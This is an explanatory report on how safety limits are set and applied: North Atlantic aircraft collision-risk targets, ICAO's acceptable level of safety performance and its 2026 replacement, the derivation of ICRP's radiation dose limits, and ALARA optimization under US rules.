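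But the states have responded to the errors. The same briefing mentions two deviations that went undetected for 170 and 77 minutes, and proposes satellite surveillance to close the gaps. Controllers now ask crews to confirm their assigned route by data link. In 2025 they prevented 90% of the deviations that arose when crews followed, or were about to follow, their original flight plan instead of their clearance. The target still prompts this kind of work, but it no longer determines whether the spacing is acceptable, as it did in the 1960s.

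Increased reporting explains little of the rise in the vertical estimate in 2024, although more reports and a crude model could make the airspace look less safe than it is. The North Atlantic agency received 369 reports for 2023, 478 for 2024 and 661 for 2025. Reports of large height deviations rose from 95 to 159 in 2024, but the number that contributed to the risk estimate rose only from 44 to 47. Better surveillance may have revealed some long deviations that would once have gone unnoticed, but this cannot be determined from the published totals.

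The evidence against the model is stronger. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of flying time that aircraft spent at unprotected altitudes fell by 37%, while the estimated vertical risk rose by 8%. This time accounted for about 90% of the estimated risk in both 2023 and 2024, so one would expect the estimate to fall too. The increase must have come largely from other inputs, such as where the errors happened, how much traffic was nearby and how closely aircraft followed the centre of their routes. ICAO attributes the higher estimate in 2024 partly to its yearly update of sideways navigation errors.

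The increase is still real, because accurate sideways navigation makes vertical collisions more likely. To reduce this danger, ICAO asks crews to choose at random between the centreline of the route and a path one or two nautical miles to the right. In November 2024 an aircraft climbed without clearance and levelled off beside another on the same track, whose crew happened to be flying two miles to the right. Not all airlines follow the procedure. In 2025 one airline used the one-mile offset on 99.9% of its flights, which defeats the purpose of choosing at random, and another stayed on the centreline 70% of the time.

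The 2025 estimate is about two and a half times the target even without its two worst events. There is no good reason to leave such events out, because a long, unnoticed flight at the wrong altitude is one of the most likely causes of a collision between aircraft over the ocean. The region is therefore probably above its target, but how far above is uncertain.

### A new model for 2026

The mathematicians' group is revising the model and will apply the new version to data from 2026 onwards. ICAO expects it to represent the surrounding traffic more accurately and to reduce the influence of unusually long events.

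Better traffic data is a clear improvement. Giving long events less influence is harder to judge. It may be justified where controllers can now see an aircraft at the wrong altitude and steer others away from it, because the old model was designed for an ocean without surveillance. But if the new model gives these events less weight only because they are rare and make the estimate fluctuate, it will discount some of the most dangerous errors.

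The United States objected to much the same thing around 1980. The lateral estimate fell by 36% in 2024, partly because there were fewer long deviations and partly because the analysts began to allow for the offsets that crews fly. The following year it met the target for the first time since 2021. Allowing for the offsets was reasonable because they reduce the risk, but some of the fall came from the change in calculation and not from any change in how aircraft flew that year, and the two are easily confused.

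ICAO could avoid this confusion by running the 2025 data through both models and publishing both results. Otherwise, if the vertical estimate for 2026 drops below 5, nobody outside the working group will be able to tell how much of the drop reflects a real fall in risk and how much comes from the change of model.

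## Acceptable safety levels set by each state in aviation

The collision target, 5 × 10⁻⁹ for each dimension, is a shared figure for a single danger. For aviation safety as a whole, ICAO instead required each state, from 2013, to set its own "acceptable level of safety performance" (ALoSP), including the numbers. Many states never worked out how to do this. On 26 November 2026 a different requirement replaced it, under which states must measure safety but no longer have to say what level is acceptable.

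### What ICAO asked for

The idea of acceptable safety levels grew out of safety management, the systematic search for hazards before they cause accidents. According to EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, provisions on safety management became applicable in November 2001 in Annex 11, ICAO's standards for air traffic services. ICAO put similar provisions into its annexes on licensing, aircraft operation, airworthiness, accident investigation and aerodromes. In February 2013 ICAO's Council brought them together in a new Annex 19.

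Regulators have traditionally written detailed rules and sent inspectors to check that companies follow them. SKYbrary's *Acceptable Level of Safety Performance (ALoSP)* (2025), an entry in an online aviation safety encyclopaedia, explains that this takes many specialists and often hinders new technology. Under ALoSP, the rules stay in force, but the regulator also sets levels of safety that airlines, airports and air traffic control organisations must show that they achieve.

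A state expressed its level through indicators, targets and alert levels. An indicator is something the state counts, a target is the value it wants to reach, and an alert level is the value at which it starts looking for a problem. EUROCONTROL's *Draft Advisory Material for the Establishment of a Risk Classification Scheme* (2008) lists a total of 342 to 412 serious air traffic incidents a year reported by 29 states from 2001 to 2006, with an average of 372. If the 29 states were one country, it might choose a target of 335, a tenth below the average, and an alert level of 428, two standard deviations above the average. A state would normally use a rate per flight or flight hour instead of a count, since the number of incidents tends to grow with traffic.

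### Europe's figure for air traffic management

European states did agree on one number for air traffic management (ATM), which covers controllers, their procedures and equipment, and the related functions on board aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) sets a maximum rate of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, for accidents to which ATM directly contributes. ICAO's similar figure of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ covers only mid-air collisions between cruising aircraft. The European maximum also includes collisions on the ground and cases where a crew flies a working aircraft into terrain, if ATM directly contributed.

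EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) explains the calculation. Analysts estimated that ATM had directly contributed to 2% of the accidents from 1988 to 1999, which gave a yearly number of ATM accidents. European policy was that accidents should not increase as traffic grew, so they divided that number by the flight hours forecast for 2015 to get the permitted rate. Under this method, the permitted rate halves if traffic doubles.

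States could repeat the calculation with their own accidents and traffic. If the result was more lenient than the European figure, they were to use the European figure. If it was stricter, they could use either. A state with no accidents on record could adopt the European figure, so its national level did not reflect its own safety.

The ceiling's scope is harder to define. EUROCONTROL counts a contribution as direct if the accident would not have happened without an ATM event. Suppose a crew mishears an instruction and reads it back wrongly, the controller does not notice, and the aircraft hits a hill. This counts as an ATM accident because of the controller's mistake, even though the crew's mistake was just as necessary. EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application* calls it "surprisingly difficult" to define ATM and its direct contribution unambiguously.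 Different groups define the boundary of ATM differently, and that boundary may change with technology.

The number also depends on the method and scope. When the same analysts started from 129 fatal accidents to large Western jets between 1990 and 2002, they arrived at 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, about 60% higher. The 2008 draft proposed a lower ceiling of 10⁻⁸ for 2020, even though it also counted indirect contributions to accidents.

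In 2005 the European Union wrote EUROCONTROL's requirements into law but left out the figure of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸, on the grounds that quantified targets were not yet mature enough for legislation. European states and their air traffic services still use the figure when they define their own targets, according to SKYbrary's *Quantitative Safety Levels*.

### Why states struggled

Accidents are too rare for their yearly count to be a good measure of safety. The 29 European states reported 40 accidents with a direct or indirect air traffic management contribution between 1999 and 2006, about one per state every six years. The yearly totals were 1, 8, 9, 4, 1, 10, 2 and 5. Even with all 29 states pooled, an alert level two standard deviations above the average would be about 12 accidents a year, so the rise from 1 in 2003 to 10 in 2004 would not have triggered it.

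A single state can learn even less from its own record. The 29 states had about 15 million flight hours in 2006. At that traffic level, the European ceiling allows roughly one accident with a direct ATM contribution every four years. For a state with half a million flight hours a year, it allows one about every 130 years.

Incidents are more common, but a state can use them only if people report them and it has kept the reports for years. In a survey by EUROCONTROL (2017), 83% of the responding states had trouble setting targets, 79% had trouble choosing indicators, and 46% lacked the historical data to base targets on. After checking the answers against other evidence, EUROCONTROL concluded that 7 of 35 member states had fully established an ALoSP, 14 had done so partly and 14 had not. Small states have less to measure but also less data. None of the smallest aviation systems, those with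 up to ten airlines, airports and air traffic control organisations, had a complete ALoSP, although EUROCONTROL had expected large systems to find the task hardest.

The results could not be compared between countries either. States reported between 0 and 75 indicators, and only 7 of the 18 that answered the question used ICAO's definition of ALoSP. Two states could both say they had reached an acceptable level while measuring entirely different things.

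The word "acceptable" also caused difficulty. In October 2018 Australia, Brazil, Canada, Singapore, the European Union's members and many other states submitted a joint paper to an ICAO conference, *Challenges with the Implementation of the Concept of Acceptable Level of Safety* (2018). They pointed out that the term implies a pass or a fail for a state's whole aviation system. If a state had six indicators, it was unclear whether missing the target for one, or for three, meant that it had failed, and whether some indicators should count for more than others. Some states had avoided these questions by using a single figure for accidents or deaths, but had then found it politically awkward to announce an acceptable accident rate. Others reviewed their indicators periodically and made a judgment, which was workable but, as the paper conceded, did not establish what level was acceptable.

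In *Acceptable Level of Safety Performance (AloSP)* (2021), specialists from EU member states argued that one aggregate level is a poor management tool because good results in some parts of aviation can hide a serious danger in another. After explaining the legal background, they stopped using the term ALoSP.

### What states must do now

ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) removes the old standard's requirement that "States shall establish the acceptable level of safety performance" to be achieved through their state safety programme, the laws and activities with which a state manages aviation safety. It also rewrites several surrounding provisions.

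| Subject | Before | Since 26 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of safety | States must set an acceptable level | States must set indicators, and targets "where appropriate" |
| Safety policy and objectives | States should have them | States must have them, document them and review them periodically |
| Risks found at state level | States should have a process for managing them | States must have documented processes for managing them |
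| Safety performance of airlines, airports and other providers | States should review it periodically | States must monitor it, and must periodically assess most providers' safety management systems |
| Indicators and targets that providers set for themselves | States should make sure they are acceptable | ICAO has deleted this recommendation |

The indicators must track both the safety of the state's civil aviation system and the state's progress towards its own safety objectives. ICAO defines an objective as a statement of a desired safety outcome, which need not contain a number, and it allows states to support the indicators with "qualitative means". A state could therefore comply with indicators and no targets if it judged that targets were not appropriate.

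The amendment is stricter in most other respects, since much of what ICAO used to recommend is now a standard, but it is looser on publication. ICAO used to recommend that states publish their safety policy and objectives. The marked-up text in ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026) replaces "published" with "documented". States must still communicate their policy and objectives to the aviation community and others with an influence on safety, but not necessarily to the public.

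ICAO attributes the change to states' difficulties with ALoSP, and estimates that aviation authorities and companies will need two to five years to develop the necessary skills and find meaningful indicators. It has kept its definition of safety, under which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". Annex 19 still relies on the idea of an acceptable level but no longer requires anyone to specify it.

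### How an ICAO standard becomes binding

In April 2023 ICAO sent its proposals to governments for comment. By the time it completed its review, 83 states had replied, fewer than half of its members. The Council adopted the amendment on 23 June 2025, and states had until 4 November to register disapproval. A majority of members, 97 of 193, would have had to disapprove to block it. ICAO told governments that it would treat no reply as no disapproval.

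ICAO describes its standards as having "conditional binding force", which means that a standard binds a state except where the state has notified a difference. A state that disapproves of a standard and is outvoted is still bound, because disapproval does not count as notice of a difference under Article 38. The state had to give that notice separately by 26 October 2026.

The state has to identify the provision, describe the difference, give its reasons and say whether it plans to comply later. It also has to classify its own requirement as stricter than ICAO's, a different means to the same end, or less protective, which includes having no rule. ICAO passes the information to other states so that airlines and air traffic services know which rules differ from the standard.

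This system relies on states to report their own shortcomings, and ICAO acknowledges that they do not always do so on time. As Article 38 is worded, the 28 European states without a complete ALoSP in 2017 should have notified ICAO of a difference. The duty to notify now also covers the many recommendations that ICAO has turned into standards.

### Local levels or a common standard?

Letting states set their own priorities makes sense because their risks differ. The EU specialists note that icing is a bigger problem in northern and mountainous countries, while other countries have more trouble with gliders and leisure aircraft near busy airports. A single list of targets would make some states spend effort on minor risks and neglect serious ones. As a compromise, EU member states work from a shared European safety plan, but each may set aside risks it considers irrelevant if it tells the EU's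 aviation safety agency why.

The argument for common numbers is that everyone understands them in the same way. SKYbrary adds that a manufacturer can design equipment to a numerical target without analysing the entire air traffic system. Common numbers also matter to foreign passengers, who have no say in the level of safety that an airline's government accepts.

Evidence from Europe suggests that ALoSP was never a common standard, so Amendment 2 did not end one. States had chosen different indicators and definitions from the start. The common minimum in aviation is the rest of ICAO's standards, which ALoSP never replaced.

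A government no longer has to commit in advance to a minimum acceptable level of safety. Few had done so convincingly, but the duty at least allowed critics to ask for that commitment. Over the North Atlantic, published estimates of collision risk show how far the region is above its target, and the states have to explain why. If a state has indicators but no targets, outsiders can see whether its figures are rising or falling, but they cannot hold it to a specific level.

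## Radiation: how the 1 mSv and 20 mSv dose limits were derived

Nearly all countries have set the same legal limits on radiation dose, an average of 20 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for members of the public. ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) gives the case for both. Unlike ICAO, which never explained why its panel picked one collision target out of a range, ICRP published the risks it had calculated for each dose it considered. Readers can therefore see how much of its reasoning was calculation and how much was judgment.

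### From a tolerance dose to an accepted risk

In 1934 ICRP, then called the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, recommended a "tolerance dose" for radiation workers. This was an amount the body was thought to withstand day after day without harm. The early limits were mainly meant to prevent injuries that doctors could observe directly, such as skin burns, rather than cancer.

ICRP cut the yearly limit for workers to about a third of its 1934 level by 1950, and to about a third of that by 1958, when it reached the equivalent of 50 mSv. These cuts imply that the 1934 limit was roughly 450 mSv a year, more than 20 times today's average limit of 20 mSv. The comparison is approximate because ICRP has expressed its limits in different ways over the years.

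ICRP also changed the purpose of the limits, using them to restrict cancer and hereditary disease, for which nobody could show a safe dose. *The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*, a summary of its earlier recommendations, reports that the commission found no practical alternative to the linear no-threshold assumption. Under that assumption, a limit could no longer separate safe doses from dangerous ones, which undermined the idea of a tolerance dose.

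ICRP first set the limit for members of the public by dividing the workers' limit by ten. It pointed out that the public includes children, and that members of the public have not chosen the exposure, do not have their doses monitored, and already face the risks of their own jobs. These are good reasons for a lower limit, but they do not explain why it should be ten times lower.

### The comparison with safe industries

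In 1977 ICRP tried to justify the workers' limit by comparing radiation with other dangers at work. In industries that people regarded as safe, accidents killed about 100 workers in every million each year. ICRP assumed that some groups within those industries ran ten times the average risk, or one in 1,000 a year, and treated this as the most that a radiation worker should face. It estimated the chance of a fatal cancer at 1.25% per sievert (1,000 mSv). For a worker who received the full 50 mSv in a year, the added risk was therefore:

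0.05 Sv × 1.25% per Sv = 0.0625%, or 625 in a million

This was below 1,000 in a million, so the limit passed. If the average radiation worker received a tenth of the limit, the average risk would be about 63 in a million, also below the average for safe industries.

The 50 mSv limit was already almost 20 years old by then, so the comparison was a justification after the fact. If only deaths were counted, a limit of 80 mSv would have passed the same test.

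By 1990 ICRP had stopped basing its dose limits on accident rates in other industries. Industrial safety standards vary between countries and change over time. Accident statistics are averages for whole industries, whereas a dose limit has to protect the most exposed worker, even if most colleagues receive very little radiation. A fatal accident at work shortens life by about 35 years, compared with 13 to 20 years for a fatal cancer caused by radiation. ICRP also saw little reason to believe that society expects the same level of safety in every industry.

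Some of these faults had made the limit too strict. ICRP thought the dose limit would have been higher if the comparison had counted injuries and illnesses as well as deaths on both sides.

### Why the risk estimates rose

The figure of 1.25% per sievert did not last either. The best evidence on radiation and cancer comes from a study of about 80,000 survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, of both sexes and all ages, whose doses ranged from trivial to almost certainly fatal. Researchers calculate the risk per sievert from the number of extra cancers among the survivors and the amount of radiation each received, and both numbers changed in the 1980s.

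According to a reassessment of the doses completed in the mid-1980s, the Hiroshima bomb had exposed survivors to far fewer neutrons than previously calculated. Neutrons do more damage than gamma rays for the same amount of energy, and analysts had attributed many of the cancers to them. Analysts now had to attribute most of those cancers to gamma rays, so the estimated risk from gamma rays went up.

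As the survivors aged, the estimated number of cancer deaths due to the bombs rose from 205 by 1975 to 340 by 1985, according to *Risks Associated with Ionising Radiations*. The excess grew roughly in step with the ordinary cancer rate, which rises steeply with age. In 1977 ICRP had used an additive model, in which a dose adds about the same number of deaths each year after an initial delay. The newer data better fitted a multiplicative model, in which a dose raises a person's cancer risk by a certain percentage for life. That increase makes little difference at 40 and a large one at 75.

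The choice of model matters because about 60% of the survivors were still alive in 1990, and most of the cancers yet to appear would be in people who had been under 20 when the bombs fell. The multiplicative model predicts about twice as many deaths in total, though at older ages.

Data from atomic bomb survivors then gave a fatal cancer risk of about 8% per sievert for people of working age and 10% for the whole population, including children. ICRP halved both figures because, in experiments on cells and animals, radiation usually does less harm per unit of dose when the dose is low or spread over time. The resulting risk coefficients were 4% per sievert for workers and 5% for the whole population, three to four times the 1977 estimate.

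### Four trial doses

To choose a new limit, ICRP considered workers who received a constant dose of 10, 20, 30 or 50 mSv a year from age 18 to 65. For each dose, it calculated the added risk of dying of cancer at every age, allowing for the delay before a cancer appears and the chance that the worker dies of something else first.

| Yearly dose (mSv) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate dose over a working life (Sv) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
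| Lifetime probability of death from a radiation-induced cancer (%) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| Allowance for non-fatal cancer (%) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Allowance for hereditary disease (%) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Total harm (%, rounded) | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Years of life lost if the death occurs | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Average loss of life expectancy at 18 (years) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
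| Added risk of death in the year at age 50 (per million) | 114 | 230 | 340 | 570 |
| Added risk of death in the year at age 65 (per million) | 445 | 890 | 1,300 | 2,200 |

The allowances convert other kinds of harm into an equivalent number of deaths. A non-fatal cancer counts for more if its type is usually fatal than if it is easily cured. The years lost per death are the same in every column because a higher dose makes death from cancer more likely but hardly changes the age at which it occurs, which is most likely to be about 78.

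The two bottom rows show why ICRP could not simply update the 1977 calculation. In 1977 it had assumed that a worker at the limit faced an added risk of 625 in a million at every age. Under the new estimates, that risk corresponded to a little more than 50 mSv a year for a worker of 50, about 15 mSv for a worker of 65, and about 10 mSv for a former worker of 70. Keeping the same risk could therefore mean almost any limit between 10 and 50 mSv, depending on the age ICRP chose for the comparison.

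ICRP instead considered all the consequences together. It used much the same three categories of risk as Britain's HSE and set the dose limit at the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable risk.

ICRP concluded that 50 mSv a year was probably too high. At that dose, workers would have a more than 8% chance of dying from radiation received at work, and would lose 1.1 years of life on average. ICRP thought that most people would find this excessive, especially in occupations that were often new and ought to be "setting an example". It then judged that nobody should receive more than about 1 Sv in a full working life, and that protection should be good enough that workers would rarely come close to that.

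This argument is persuasive against 50 mSv but much weaker as a case for 20 mSv. ICRP gave no reason why a 3.6% chance of death is tolerable and a 5.3% chance is not, and it described its approach as "inevitably subjective". ICRP no longer relied on the old yardstick, but that yardstick gives some support to 20 mSv, because at doses below 20 mSv a year the added risk stays under one in 1,000 a year until age 65. In 1983, a study group of Britain's Royal Society had suggested that a risk of one in 1,000 a year was not totally unacceptable if the worker knew about it, benefited from the job, and could see that the employer had done everything reasonable to reduce it.

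### From 1 Sv in a career to 20 mSv a year

One sievert spread over 47 years is about 21 mSv a year. If ICRP had written the limit as a lifetime total, a worker might have used up most of it in the first few years, expecting lower doses later that never came. Employers and regulators would also have had to decide what to do with a 45-year-old who had reached the total and knew no other trade. But a strict yearly limit would not have allowed for a year of unusually high exposure.

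The compromise was 100 mSv in five years, an average of 20 mSv a year, with no more than 50 mSv, the old annual limit, in any single year. ICRP suggested that regulators might use fixed five-year calendar periods. A worker could then receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two years of the next, or 200 mSv in four years, without exceeding the limit.

The same limit applies to men and women. For a woman who has declared a pregnancy, ICRP recommended a further limit of 2 mSv at the surface of her abdomen until the birth. It also set separate limits for the skin and the lens of the eye, because the whole-body dose limit does not always protect them. If a worker exceeds the limit, ICRP wanted the regulator to investigate the plant but saw no need to restrict the worker's later exposure.

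### The public limit

For members of the public, ICRP first tried the same method, calculating the consequences of receiving between 1 and 5 mSv every year from birth. The lifetime probability of death from a radiation-induced cancer was 0.4% at 1 mSv a year, 0.8% at 2 mSv and 2% at 5 mSv. ICRP found it much harder than with workers to decide at what dose these consequences became unacceptable. These probabilities supported a limit not much above 1 mSv a year, but even 5 mSv a year made very little difference to a person's chance of dying at any given age.

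ICRP therefore added a second argument, from natural radiation. Natural sources other than radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground, give people about 1 mSv a year. The dose is at least twice as large at high altitudes and on some kinds of rock. People do not treat these differences as unacceptable, and hardly anyone considers them when deciding where to live. An extra 1 mSv a year from human activities is about what a person might add by moving from a low-lying town to a mountain one. Based on both arguments, ICRP recommended a limit of 1 mSv a year, with a higher dose allowed in special circumstances if the five-year average stays within 1 mSv a year.

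The comparison with natural radiation supports the limit less strongly than it seems to. It depends on leaving out radon, which ICRP did because doses from it vary so much. With radon included, the average in Britain is 2.3 mSv a year and doses differ far more between homes, so the same argument could have justified a considerably higher limit. People may also accept a risk from the rocks under their town that they would refuse from a factory. ICRP partly conceded this point, saying that a dose that is small compared with the natural background does not significantly change a person's risk, but that this does not in itself justify the activity that causes the dose.

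A lifetime risk of 0.4% is 400 times WHO's level of one in 100,000 for a cancer-causing chemical in drinking water. However, WHO's level applies to a single substance, whereas the dose limit covers all regulated sources together, and ICRP expects the dose from each source to stay well below that limit.

### The added risk at each limit

The coefficients turn a dose into an approximate risk of fatal cancer. For a member of the public who receives 1 mSv in one year:

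0.001 Sv × 5% per Sv = 0.005%, or one in 20,000

For a worker who receives 20 mSv in each of 47 years:

47 × 0.020 Sv = 0.94 Sv

0.94 Sv × 4% per Sv ≈ 3.8%, or about one in 27

ICRP's own calculation, which follows the risk year by year, gives the 3.6% in the table. Of 1,000 such workers, about 36 would die of a cancer caused by their work, each losing about 13 years of life, and the other 964 would lose nothing. The average loss across all 1,000 is half a year. For comparison, cancer from all causes accounts for up to a quarter of deaths.

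When ICRP revised its recommendations in 2007, its estimates of cancer risk changed little, but its estimate of the risk of hereditary disease fell. The 2007 coefficients for cancer are 5.5% per sievert for the whole population and 4.1% for adults of working age. They include non-fatal cancers, weighted by severity. With these coefficients, the cancer risk is one in 18,000 from a year at 1 mSv and 3.9% from a career at 20 mSv a year.

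These calculations are for an average person. The real risk varies with age, sex and population, as ICRPaedia points out. A dose of 1 mSv poses a higher risk to a child than to a pensioner.

### Where the evidence ends

Among the atomic bomb survivors, the excess of cancers is statistically clear only above about 0.2 Sv, with weaker evidence at around 0.05 Sv. The public limit of 1 mSv a year is 200 times lower than 0.2 Sv, so the risk of one in 20,000 is extrapolated from higher doses rather than observed. A worker who receives 20 mSv a year throughout a career accumulates a dose at which the survivors did develop more cancers, but over decades rather than in an instant.

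ICRP halved the risk estimate to allow for this difference, and admitted that the factor of two was "somewhat arbitrary". Without the halving, a worker receiving 10 mSv a year would have had about the same estimated risk of death that ICRP accepted at 20 mSv, so the same judgment about tolerable risk would have led to a limit of 10 mSv.

The choice between the additive and multiplicative models could have moved the limit in the other direction. Under the additive model, the lifetime probability of death at 30 mSv a year is 3.4%, slightly less than the 3.6% that ICRP accepted. But the additive model also predicts earlier deaths, with about 20 years of life lost per death instead of 13, so the average loss of life expectancy is almost the same in both models. This is a good argument for ICRP's decision to look at several measures of harm, because the choice of model affects the probability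 of death much more than the years of life lost on average.

ICRP called the choice of limit "mainly a value judgment", which even perfect data would not have settled. It also noticed how much the presentation of a risk affects whether it seems acceptable. The risk from a career at 50 mSv a year sounds tolerable when described as a change in a worker's chance of dying at any given age that is smaller than the existing difference between men and women, but not when described as an 8.6% chance of a fatal cancer.

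### Adoption, and the American exception

ICRP accepted that other societies might judge these risks differently, but it preferred that they set stricter targets for particular sources and industries rather than change the limits. By the mid-2000s, according to ICRP, international safety standards and the laws of nearly all countries contained the 1990 limits. ICRP kept the limits unchanged in 2007 after two rounds of public consultation.

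The main international text is the IAEA's Basic Safety Standards, which use ICRP's limits for workers of 20 mSv a year averaged over five years and 50 mSv in any one year. The European Union's Directive 2013/59/Euratom is slightly stricter, limiting workers to 20 mSv in any single year. National authorities may authorise up to 50 mSv in a year in special circumstances, provided the annual average over any five consecutive years doesn't exceed 20 mSv. Both texts set the public limit at 1 mSv a year.

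The United States adopted 1 mSv for the public but kept 50 mSv a year for workers, with no five-year average. This was partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials, had spent years rewriting its rules to follow the 1977 recommendations. It issued the new rules in 1991, just as ICRP replaced those recommendations. Cost was also a concern. In a discussion following a May 2009 proposal, the American delegation to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) asked how much it had "cost" to implement the 1990 recommendations.

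The US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements chose a different compromise. It kept the yearly limit of 50 mSv and capped the lifetime total at 10 mSv multiplied by the worker's age, though only as a guideline, according to Windows to the Universe's *Radiation Dose Limits (mSv) for the Rest of Us*. A worker who followed the guideline would have received at most 650 mSv by the age of 65, well below ICRP's 1 Sv.

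The 50 mSv limit will probably remain after the current overhaul of American radiation rules. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to adopt "science-based radiation limits", and in July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the dose limits would not change. On 21 August the rule was still a proposal, and the NRC's chairman, Nieh (2026), refused a senator's request to extend the public comment period.

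The NRC told McDermott that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. That is reasonable for a single year at 50 mSv, a dose at which the survivors' data show at most weak signs of harm, but not for a career at the limit. American law allows a worker to receive 50 mSv every year from age 18 to 65, the trial dose that ICRP rejected in 1990.

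## Radiation: why the limits rarely bind and optimization does the work

Few radiation workers receive close to ICRP's limit of 20 mSv a year. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses the effects of radiation, estimated that about 24 million people worked with or around radiation in 2010–2014 and received about 1.2 mSv a year on average, according to the UN Information Service (2022). That is 6% of the limit and a third less than the 1.8 mSv that the committee estimated for 1995–1999. Optimization, the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) even when they are already legal, explains much of why doses are this low.

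### How far below the limit workers are

Just over half of the 24 million workers received their dose from natural sources, for example in coal mines or on aircraft, which fly above much of the air that absorbs cosmic rays. Mining is the largest natural source of exposure at work, and medicine is the largest artificial one.

The United States publishes more detailed figures every year. NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* covers 166 licence holders, which monitored 90,579 people. Fewer than half, 42,352, received a measurable dose. Their average dose was 1.6 mSv, about 3% of the American limit of 50 mSv a year.

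An average can include people with much higher doses. More than 22,000 of the workers had records with two or more employers, because contractors follow refuelling shutdowns from one plant to the next. Counting each record as a separate person would lower the average from 1.6 to 1.1 mSv, because a contractor's yearly dose would be split across several records. Workers at boiling-water reactors, where slightly radioactive steam from the core drives the turbine, received about three times as much radiation per reactor as those at pressurized-water reactors. Industrial radiographers, who check welds with portable radioactive sources, usually have higher doses than reactor staff.

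Adding up everyone's dose gives the collective dose, measured in person-millisieverts (person-mSv). The American total for 2024 was 68,160 person-mSv. With ICRP's 1990 coefficient for workers, 4% per sievert, it corresponds to about three eventual cancer deaths:

68.16 person-Sv × 4% per Sv ≈ 2.7

If all 42,352 workers had received 20 mSv instead, the same calculation would give about 34 deaths from one year's work, even though nobody would have exceeded ICRP's limit.

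### How optimization works

The dose limit covers all regulated sources together, but an operator controls only its own. Planners therefore use a dose constraint, a lower ceiling on what any one person may receive from a single source. Suppose three plants discharge small amounts of radioactivity near the same town. If each plans for no resident to receive more than 0.3 mSv a year from it, the planned total is at most 0.9 mSv, which is within the public limit of 1 mSv. Unlike exceeding the limit, exceeding a constraint is not in itself an offence, because a constraint is a planning tool. The operator is expected to find out what went wrong and change the plan.

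Even when expected doses are within the constraint, the operator looks for worthwhile reductions before a job starts. A planner estimates the total dose by multiplying the dose rate at the workplace by the hours and the number of people needed, then considers how to lower it. Waiting a few days may let short-lived radioactivity decay. Rehearsing on a dummy valve will shorten the crew's time beside the real one, and remote tools or shielding may reduce the dose rate. During the job, alarms warn workers whose dose is rising faster than planned, and afterwards the planner compares the actual doses with the forecast.

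Some of these measures cost little. For the others, the planner needs to know how much avoiding a given dose is worth. In 1995 the NRC valued a person-rem, an older unit equal to 10 person-mSv, at $2,000. It later raised the figure to $5,200 in 2014 prices, or $520 per person-mSv. At ICRP's coefficient of 5% per sievert for the whole population, this is about $10 million per cancer death avoided.

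### Is the shield worth buying?

Ten workers have to replace a valve, and each will spend 20 hours where the dose rate is 0.2 mSv an hour. Each would receive 4 mSv, which is legal everywhere, and their collective dose would be 40 person-mSv. A layer of lead costing $6,000 would halve the dose rate, saving 20 person-mSv. But somebody has to fit the lead, which takes ten hours of labour at the unshielded dose rate and uses up part of the saving:

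20 − (10 × 0.2) = 18 person-mSv

18 × $520 = $9,360

The benefit is greater than the cost, so the plant should buy the lead. A second layer, at the same price, would halve the dose rate again. It would save another 10 person-mSv on the job, and fitting it behind the first layer would cost 1 person-mSv:

10 − (10 × 0.1) = 9 person-mSv

9 × $520 = $4,680

The second layer costs $6,000, which is more than it is worth by the NRC's valuation, so the plant should stop at one layer even though each worker still receives about 2 mSv from the job.

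The answer depends heavily on the value of a person-millisievert. At $700, the plant should buy both layers, but at the 1995 value of $200, even the first would not be worth buying. The calculation also treats 1 mSv to each of 40 people as equal to 40 mSv to one person, so without dose constraints and limits, a planner who looked only at the total might give all the highest-dose jobs to the fastest welder.

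Doses at nuclear plants have fallen steadily around the world since the early 1990s. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Thirty-First Annual Report of the ISOE Programme, 2021* (2025) credits effective ALARA regulations, new technology, changes to plant design and better water chemistry. Nobody can cleanly separate these causes, because a company may redesign a plant or change its water chemistry to reduce doses.

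### Does "reasonably" tell anyone when to stop?

Critics of ALARA say that real plants go further than is reasonable to reduce doses, and the NRC has come to agree. In its 2026 proposal to rewrite the American radiation rules, the NRC argues that the test of reasonableness has gradually become an expectation that companies will use any available means of reducing dose, however little it achieves. It says that companies cannot tell when they have done enough, and that inspectors may enforce the duty inconsistently. As evidence, it notes that companies differ widely in how much they will pay to avoid a given dose, and that they generally set that amount well above the NRC's own figure.

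Five years earlier, the NRC had defended the principle. Three petitions filed in 2015 asked it to abandon the linear no-threshold assumption, double the workers' limit to 100 mSv a year, raise the public limit to match and delete ALARA. The petitioners relied on hormesis, the idea that low doses of radiation are good for people. In 2021 the NRC rejected all three petitions, finding no compelling evidence for hormesis and no authoritative scientific body that supported it as a basis for regulation. To the complaint about cost, it replied that companies must take reasonable measures to track doses and, where necessary, reduce them, but do not have to reach the lowest possible dose. The NRC still considers this description of the duty correct, and says the problem is how companies and inspectors apply it.

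Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, similarly defends ALARA. He told Fortune (2026) that the principle became a political target partly because some people wrongly think it requires the lowest possible dose at any cost, when it allows tradeoffs. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, agreed that the requirement can be hard to regulate and that more clarity would help. She had expected the NRC to keep the principle and explain what "reasonable" means, but she was open to being convinced that the replacement would work as well.

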